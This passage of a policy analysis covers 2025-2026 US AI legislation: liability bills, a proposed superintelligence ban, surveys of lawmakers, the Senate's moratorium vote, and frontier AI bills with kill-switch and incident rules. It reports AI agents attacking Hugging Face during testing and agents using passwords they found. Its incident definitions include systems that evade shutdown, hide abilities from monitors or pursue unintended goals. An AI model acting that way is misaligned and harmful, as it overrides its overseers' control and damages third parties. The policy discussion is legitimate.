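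The billing company knowingly ran the agent, so a dispute under the Hawley-Murphy bill would be about whether it was reckless. The case against it would be strong if its logs showed that the agent had used other people's passwords twice the month before, and a manager had left it running anyway, but weak if the company had followed the developer's instructions and seen no sign of trouble.

The developer could be liable without knowing anything about this hospital. If its tests before release had shown that the agent often used passwords it found, the developer would have known that the agent could hack. The court would then ask what the developer had done to prevent it. The developer would probably lose if it had done nothing, but it would have a good defence if it had trained the agent to stop at a refused login and supplied a monitor to catch failures, especially if the billing company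 had switched off the monitor.

Both companies may therefore be liable, or only one, or neither. If neither is, the hospital has to rely on other laws. The AI LEAD Act would help it more in that case because it includes some strict liability, so a company can owe damages even if it was careful.

The contract between the two companies might also affect who pays. Dickinson Wright says that one large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A clause like that could leave the billing company paying both companies' shares of the damages. The hospital could still sue the developer, because the hospital never signed the contract.

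### Whether developers should pay

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues from the right that the people who commit a crime should answer for it. It compares the proposal to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison works well when a criminal tells an agent to hack a bank, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, because no outside criminal gave the order and the company running the agents had also built them. That attack is more like a brake failure, for which a carmaker does have to pay.

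Criminal penalties raise a harder problem. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. They also said that responsibility is hard to assign when several people have modified an open-source model. The "reason to know" standard makes the problem of intent worse, because a developer could be prosecuted for a danger it overlooked. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping that standard for civil claims and requiring recklessness for a criminal conviction.

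Republican colleagues also raised China when Hawley made his case at the September hearing. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country had to keep innovating and not fall behind. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had made the same objection to his earlier bills. Liability takes up companies' time and money, but it doesn't forbid them to train or release a model, so it would probably slow them less than a long government review.

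Another objection is that courts usually award damages after someone has been hurt. Supporters answer that the prospect of paying changes what companies do beforehand. Suppose a safeguard would cut hospital crashes like the one above from five a year to one. Each crash costs $2 million, and the safeguard costs the developer $3 million a year. A developer that never pays for crashes saves $3 million a year by leaving the safeguard out. A developer that has to pay for them would spend $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, so it includes the safeguard.

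The threat of damages is still too weak a deterrent for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, such as a pandemic. Murphy says his bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", which would give executives a reason to be careful even if their company could never pay the damages. Keith's panel also discussed mandatory insurance, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires owners of nuclear power stations to carry insurance and share part of the cost of a major accident at any station. Insurers could demand safety measures in advance, though no insurance fund could cover the worst catastrophes.

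Lawsuits can sometimes restrict a company before the worst harm occurs. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, a Republican, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, he wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If he won, a judge would make a decision much like one that Mitt Romney's bill would have given to a specialist federal office.

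### The proposal to ban superintelligence

A right to sue after harm occurs is of little use to someone who expects AI to kill everyone. On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban.

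MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, but Sanders's office was still calling it "forthcoming" that day. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* includes a 23 September statement in which the sponsors announced that they had introduced the bill.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would watch for dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and supervise their removal and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would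 force them to dissolve.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence between the two announcements. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three weeks later, they described a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

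The change could greatly affect which models are covered. Imagine a model that equals skilled people in 60 fields out of 100, beats them in 20, and does worse in the other 20. The first description covers this model because it matches or exceeds people across a broad range of fields, but the later one does not because the model exceeds them in only 20. Some models already on sale in 2026 might arguably fit the first description.

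Even the later version would be hard for a regulator to apply. It doesn't specify whether a model has to beat an average person or the best expert, or how to count domains. No one can safely run a direct test of whether a system could overthrow a government. Because the bill bans development as well as use, officials would also have to judge a system before it was finished. They could use computing power as a rough proxy for capability, as Biden's executive order did.

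The pause avoids part of this problem because officials could stop work on a model without deciding whether it was superintelligent. They would still need to define "advanced" AI. The pause would also affect companies immediately, while the ban might not affect any for years.

Foreign compliance is the other main difficulty. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would make international agreements American policy and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

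Reagan's example shows that rivals can agree on limits when both fear the same disaster. But a training run is easier to hide than the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty, which inspectors could count. American companies would also have to obey the ban whether or not China had agreed to one. Sanders could reasonably answer that if nobody can control superintelligence, building it first would not protect Americans, because an American one would endanger them too. Someone who thinks developers will learn to control it has much more reason to worry about the United States stopping alone.

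Some people who work on these systems support the ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, as saying that the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

### The letter of 16 September

Many campaigners wanted something between lawsuits and a ban. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate party leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer, who were working on an AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, alongside AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also signed, as did Malo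 Bourgon of MIRI and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote his state's AI safety law.

They made three demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluations of advanced models should be mandatory.
- Federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed.

The groups' case to senators was mostly about trust. They wrote that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They described the risks as catastrophic and possibly existential, and said that "our national security and the future of American communities" were at stake. They did not ask for new liability or a ban, and they never mentioned China. For these groups, the threat to national security comes from American companies' own systems, so they can use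 security language without accepting that the country has to race China.

### Who should write the rules

Hawley agrees with the letter that companies should not write the rules. At the September hearing he criticised AI executives for supporting measures that would give them a role in drafting regulations and an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He answered "no, no, no" to these proposals and said he did not want the companies "colluding any further".

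The companies have a practical reason to want an exemption. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court might find that the agreement violated antitrust law. If only one slowed down, it could lose customers to the others. Hawley suspects that companies would use the exemption to protect themselves from competitors, and the public would find it hard to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit.

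Other supporters of regulation are more willing to let companies coordinate. On 4 September Bores and two other state legislators, Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of AI development, with outside groups checking compliance. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said the agreement should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. A federal law that set the same limits for every developer would give the legislators much of what they want without the private agreement that Hawley fears. Until Congress passes one, refusing any exemption makes it harder for companies to slow down together.

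### Whether a wide agenda costs votes

Some people who make the security case for safeguards fear that adding other causes will drive Republicans away. Dean Ball made a version of this argument in 2024, when he blamed Democrats for attaching social and environmental aims to AI safety. Sanders gives Republicans similar reasons for suspicion. He has proposed the ban and the tax on AI stock, and he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing New York Democrat, have proposed a pause on building data centres.

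In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market conservative shares Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies. But he expects to disagree with Sanders about solutions, and he worries that new rules would build environmental and social goals into AI systems.

The Judiciary Committee's vote on the GUARD Act is evidence on the other side, since every Republican on the committee supported a bill that restricts AI companies. Romney's much narrower security bill never got a vote. The comparison is imperfect because it is easier to vote to protect children from chatbots than to vote to let officials block a frontier model. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Anton Leicht raises a different worry about child safety, which is that politicians will exploit public grief to pass "solve-nothing policies". The GUARD Act might protect many children, but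 it would not have required OpenAI to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Supporters could keep their causes in separate bills, as Hawley has mostly done. A Republican can then vote for the GUARD Act without accepting any claims about data centres or superintelligence. But a bill on frontier models would have to pass without the parents whose stories helped move the GUARD Act through committee.

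## What surveys and roll-call votes show about lawmakers

Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee showed that they would restrict one kind of AI product when the committee approved the GUARD Act. Researchers can study how lawmakers see AI more generally by surveying them or examining their votes. Lawmakers face no political consequences for their answers to an anonymous survey. Their votes are public, but party leaders decide which questions come to a vote and often combine many questions in one bill.

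In surveys, Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that AI is risky but disagree about how much power government should have over it. Their votes are harder to interpret, including the best-known one, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

### A survey of state legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) report on a survey they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and a staff member could answer on a legislator's behalf.

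Almost all respondents (96%) agreed that AI should be carefully managed, but someone who wanted very light rules could agree with that too. When asked to choose between the views that it was too soon to regulate AI and that the risks of waiting were too large, 65% wanted to start regulating, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties were also close on whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They differed much more on what form regulation should take and on military and police use of AI.

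| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

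Most of the other Republicans (53%) wanted government to monitor AI companies and offer them incentives without formal rules, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support a law increasing the government's own AI capacity and expertise. This weighs against Dean Ball's hope that a Republican administration would hire technical staff to study the worst risks. The parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, though only 45% of all respondents supported the requirement.

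These figures are rough because the sample included only about 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats. Even in a random sample of this size, chance could shift the 29-point gap on formal regulation by about 17 points in either direction, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Legislators who already cared about AI may also have been more likely to reply. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators. Correcting for this would raise overall support for formal regulation from just under half to just over half.

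The survey is also only indirect evidence of lawmakers' views on AI safety. Its examples of AI included spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis, and it had no questions about biological weapons or loss of control. The closest question was about autonomous weapons. Legislators were told that these weapons could improve national security and keep soldiers out of danger, but that some people feared a reckless arms race. Most Republicans thought the benefits outweighed the risks. At least in 2021, then, presenting AI as a national security issue did not by itself make Republicans more worried about it.

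### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and her colleagues wanted to know why legislators who agree about AI's risks sometimes split along party lines when a bill comes up. They looked for partisan triggers, features of a policy debate that lead legislators to divide by party, and propose four:

- how sponsors define the problem;
- which policy tool they choose, such as a duty to disclose information or a ban;
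- which groups take part in the debate;
- which policy subsystem the issue becomes part of.

A policy subsystem is the established politics of a subject such as policing or insurance, including its interest groups, its usual arguments and the parties' known positions. AI is used in so many fields that a sponsor can often choose which subsystem a bill falls under. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. For example, a sponsor who expects a partisan fight over a policing bill might present it as a bill about government use of technology.

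Idaho's legislature passed a law in 2019 on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, at first wanted proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters of the bill warned that the software could introduce racial bias into the courts. An opponent, Representative Hartgen, answered that the systems did not consider race or nationality. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys said that the existing bail system was the real injustice and that bias in the software was only theoretical.

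The bill narrowly passed out of committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement to prove an absence of bias and focused on transparency, arguing that people needed to "see inside the black box". Supporters also presented the bill as one about how the state used AI. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and this interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The final version required developers to open their documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and it passed unanimously.

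The bill also had the backing of the American Bail Coalition, which helped to write it and represents companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want limits on the software. Republicans in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among groups to listen to. In Idaho that preference helped regulation, because the industry that AI threatened was well organised and the developers were not.

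In 2021 Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing under conditions that favored a partisan split. Supporters defined the problem as discrimination against protected groups, a subject on which the parties already disagreed. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, although it only required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, without enforcement.

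A year later Colorado legislators considered a stricter measure, a pause on new facial recognition systems for police and public schools. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. It passed with some Republican votes, including those of vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Comparing the two Colorado bills gives better evidence for the theory than comparing Idaho with Colorado, because the state and many of the legislators were the same. Idaho's Republicans may have voted yes partly because their party had a supermajority and a Republican sponsored the bill.

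Jacobson and her colleagues acknowledge that they examined only four enacted laws, so they could not observe bills that failed because of partisanship. Most AI safety bills in Congress have failed.

Their theory still helps explain the national security framing, which is an attempt at subsystem shopping. Mitt Romney and his co-sponsors moved AI risk away from discrimination and corporate regulation, where Republicans expect to oppose Democrats, and towards weapons and foreign adversaries. But the office they proposed, which could block a model's release, could still divide the parties.

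Lawmakers who agree on a weak measure may also disagree about what should come next. In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties voted to make employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and her colleagues call the earlier agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have seen notification as a first step, while Republicans may have hoped it would prevent stronger rules. Lawmakers could support voluntary testing of frontier models for similarly different reasons.

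### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials' support for regulating AI grew after ChatGPT appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

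The overall rise is statistically significant, but the narrowing of the gap is not, so Republicans may not have moved more than Democrats. The two surveys also sampled different people, so they cannot show which officials changed their minds. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT is a likely cause of the rise but cannot rule out other causes.

Like the state legislators, these officials disagreed more about policy than about risk. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's effects on surveillance, misinformation and jobs. Across both surveys, 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Republicans supported this less, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support and no significant party gap, which matches the result for state legislators.

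More than half of the officials surveyed expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely, though about a quarter said they didn't know. Most thought their own governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel informed enough to make them. Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to state or federal policymakers.

Both surveys took place before Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. Republican officials therefore answered before AI safety had become associated with Biden and before Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, had made fast development his policy. Many politicians follow their party's leader on unfamiliar subjects, so these answers are weak evidence of what Republicans think in 2026. They are better evidence that Republican lawmakers had no settled objection to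 regulating AI before their leaders took a position.

### Hearings and sponsorship in Congress

Neither survey included members of Congress, so their views have to be inferred mostly from public records. *C-QUERI* (2025), which introduces a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, points out that roll-call votes, one such record, cover only issues that reach the floor and leave out the earlier stage when committees decide what to debate. Romney's bill, for instance, never came to a vote.

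Hearings show more about that earlier stage, though members can ask tough questions without supporting a bill. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they shaped what seemed reasonable by presenting some kinds of regulation as unworkable or even anti-American. If she is right, senators of both parties may have sounded alike partly because they heard from the same people. The survey of state legislators suggests that academics could widen the range of advice, since both parties were willing to listen to them on AI's ethical effects and on security and competitiveness.

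Congress looks more united in bill sponsorship than in votes. Jacobson and colleagues list 13 recent AI bills with support from both parties, on subjects including deepfake scams, deceptive election material and AI testing. Most have not had a final vote, which would show how many other members agreed with the sponsors.

### What the Senate struck in July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, and the House passed the bill. Supporters made the familiar argument against a patchwork of state laws. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas took charge of the provision.

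Republicans were using reconciliation, so the ban had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which limits such bills to budget matters. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted certain federal funds for broadband or AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

People disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) described the condition as applying only to a new $500 million fund, but opponents warned that states could lose access to the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The difference mattered a great deal to senators from rural states, because a state that might give up its share of $500 million to keep its AI laws would find it much harder to give up a share of $42 billion.

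Many opponents of the moratorium on state AI regulation were Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to it, as did 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican senators who dissented raised concerns about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

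Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most prominent of them. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and protected some laws on child safety and on AI copies of artists' voices, an important issue for Nashville's music industry. But critics said that states still could not have enforced the protected laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision.

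The Senate struck the ten-year funding condition after 4 a.m. the next day, during a session of more than 24 hours on amendments to the budget bill. Senators never voted on the five-year compromise, because Cruz had withdrawn it.

### Why supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it

Cruz voted against his own provision, so the 99 votes to remove it included people who liked the policy. He had little chance of saving it once Blackburn changed sides. Republicans held 53 seats, and all 47 Democrats voted to remove the provision, so only four Republicans had to join them to make a majority. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the amendment, made two, so the opponents needed only two more.

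Cruz suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator votes. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), and the 99 to 1 count exists only because she did. Many Republicans who supported the provision probably saw no reason to vote to keep it, since they would have lost anyway and gone on record against Republican governors and the parents of children who had died after online harm.

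They also had a much larger bill to protect. Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. One more Republican defection would have defeated it. Even a senator who strongly favoured the moratorium had good reason to drop it if keeping it might lose the party a vote for the tax and spending bill.

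Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium. He opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced that he would not run again, so his vote may not show that he was the moratorium's strongest supporter.

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz had an obvious interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also said that only hours before the vote it had looked as if it might survive. If Blackburn had stayed with Cruz, the Senate might have narrowly approved a five-year moratorium without most senators changing their opinions about AI.

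### What the vote does and doesn't establish

The vote is good evidence that in July 2025 the Senate had no majority for overriding state AI laws without replacing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued that ending the state laws was a matter of national security, "required to stay ahead of our adversaries", according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. Enough Republicans to defeat the provision found that argument weaker than their concerns about children, artists and their states' rights.

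The Senate's vote to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws is poor evidence that senators oppose preemption in general. In a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. She objected to the timing, and might accept preemption once federal protections existed. Cantwell also wanted a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI and still protect consumers.

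Senators also did not endorse any safety rule for frontier models. The public debate was mainly about deepfakes, harm to children and consumer protection. The coalition against the measure included conservatives defending states' rights and Democrats who wanted strong federal regulation, and they would probably have split over a bill that set national rules.

The budget bill that the House voted on in May combined the moratorium with tax cuts and spending, so a member's vote for it doesn't show that they wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

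### The defence bill of late 2025

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said after the Senate vote that he would keep working for it. In November 2025 House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Trump publicly urged Congress to set a single federal standard, either in that bill or separately.

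Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA was not subject to the Byrd Rule, so supporters could write a direct ban on state laws without tying it to federal money. But the bill could be filibustered, and with 53 Republican senators, supporters would have needed at least seven votes from the other side. Few Democrats had reason to provide them without strong federal rules in return. Some Republicans, including Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, also objected again.

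In early December Scalise said the defence bill (NDAA) was not the best place for the measure and that leaders would look for another. Congress passed the bill without it, and Trump instead signed his executive order against state AI laws. Leaders dropped the measure before either chamber voted on it, so no senator had to take a public position and there is no tally to compare with the 99 to 1 vote in July.

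## The frontier AI bills of 2026 and where negotiators disagreed

House Republicans failed twice in 2025 to override state AI laws, partly because they offered no federal safety rules in return. Between September 2025 and September 2026, members of both parties put such rules into bills. The sponsors agreed that advanced AI could do enormous damage but disagreed about which companies to regulate, who should test the models, and when the government should be able to stop one.

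| Bill and lead sponsors | Who it covers | Main duties | Federal body in charge | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations to train | Report on models and incidents; the biggest also need outside checks | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
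| AI Kill Switch Act: Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems | Be able to shut systems down; report incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Homeland security secretary can order a shutdown after an incident |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Developers of the most powerful models | Take part in government testing | Energy Department | Fines of at least $1 million a day for not complying |
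| Stop Rogue AI Act: Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Federal agencies and contractors; guidance for everyone else | Find, identify and control AI agents on their own networks | NIST | Each organisation can block agents on its own network |
| Secure A.I. Development Act: Mark Warner (D) | Providers of frontier models | Register models; give the National Security Agency access before release | A new AI Risk Board at NIST, and the National Security Agency | Fines of at least $100,000 a day while a model stays available |

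Sources disagree about when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June 2026, but the bill tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* gives 23 July and lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The law firm may have been thinking of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a wider discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. The FRONTIER Act supplies the text for one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

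The official U.S. House record, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), confirms that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July too. Sources give different dates for the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that its sponsors introduced it on 3 September, Gottheimer's office announced the introduction on 9 September, and WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced the following week.

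### What developers would owe under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan wrote the most detailed of these bills. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) they use the same computing threshold as Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, and they count later training of a model as well as the original run. A developer's duties then grow with its size:

- Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it, including the results of its tests for catastrophic risk. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.
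- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier judges whether the developer's plan and safeguards are good enough.

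The revenue tests spare small businesses, but they also exempt large laboratories with little revenue from some requirements. A company that had spent $3 billion on training and had nothing to sell yet would not need a safety plan or an auditor, however capable its unreleased models were. It would still have to publish a report when it deployed a model.

The sponsors define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model could contribute by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Unlike Mitt Romney in 2024, Obernolte and Trahan made loss of control part of the main duties.

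The FRONTIER Act also tries to define how safe a model must be. The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model that would bring society $300 billion in benefits but has a 2% chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $5 trillion would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion. The more useful a model is, the more risk its developer can justify, whereas Chauncey Starr's proposed limit on deaths from nuclear power would not have risen with the value of the electricity. Nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's benefits or its catastrophic risk.

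A developer doesn't need the verifier's approval to release a model. If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Commerce Department sees the results. The bill lists no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, though the department would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

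Each developer hires its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. But the verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if a model it passed turns out to be unsafe. The sponsors would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". This protection removes one of the strongest reasons for verifiers to be careful, though the sponsors may have feared that nobody would take the job without it.

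### What counts as an incident

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems, cut off users and shut the systems down entirely. In the text Lieu posted, a system meets the bill's size threshold if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

Announcing the bill, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) described a power to slow down or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because the homeland security secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. An incident can be any of the following:

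- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Most of these can happen before anyone is hurt, so the secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster. The last is so broad that it might cover an AI customer service agent that starts giving refunds to avoid complaints. But the secretary's order would have to be proportionate, and could be as mild as suspending one account.

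The July attack on Hugging Face shows a gap in this definition. Lieu and Moran exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked. The government could argue that a live attack on another company isn't red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment, but OpenAI's lawyers could respond that the exclusion also covers other structured testing. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this dispute because it treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not a test is under way. Its only exclusion for tests applies when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. But the act doesn't define loss of control, so a company might still deny that it had lost control of its model.

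A company that received a shutdown order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

A kill switch works for models that a company runs on its own computers, but it does much less for open-weight models, which anyone can run anywhere. Lieu and Moran's bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to consider how companies make their weights available when it decides which systems to cover. The bill would leave the department to work out what a shutdown duty could mean for a developer that has already published its weights.

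John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the kill switch. On 16 September he planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill switch bill by unanimous consent, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Removing the government's power to order a shutdown makes the bill easier for opponents of regulation to accept, but it also leaves the decision with the company that would lose money by shutting its product down.

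### Who should test the models

Obernolte and Trahan chose private verifiers to check models, while Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which already has the classified knowledge needed to test for nuclear dangers. The senators' bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would create a mandatory evaluation programme at the department within 90 days of becoming law. On 15 September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

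Warner's bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would require companies to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. The agency's experts are well placed to find out what a model can do to computer networks, but handing over the weights creates another copy for spies to steal. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day is also small, at about 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

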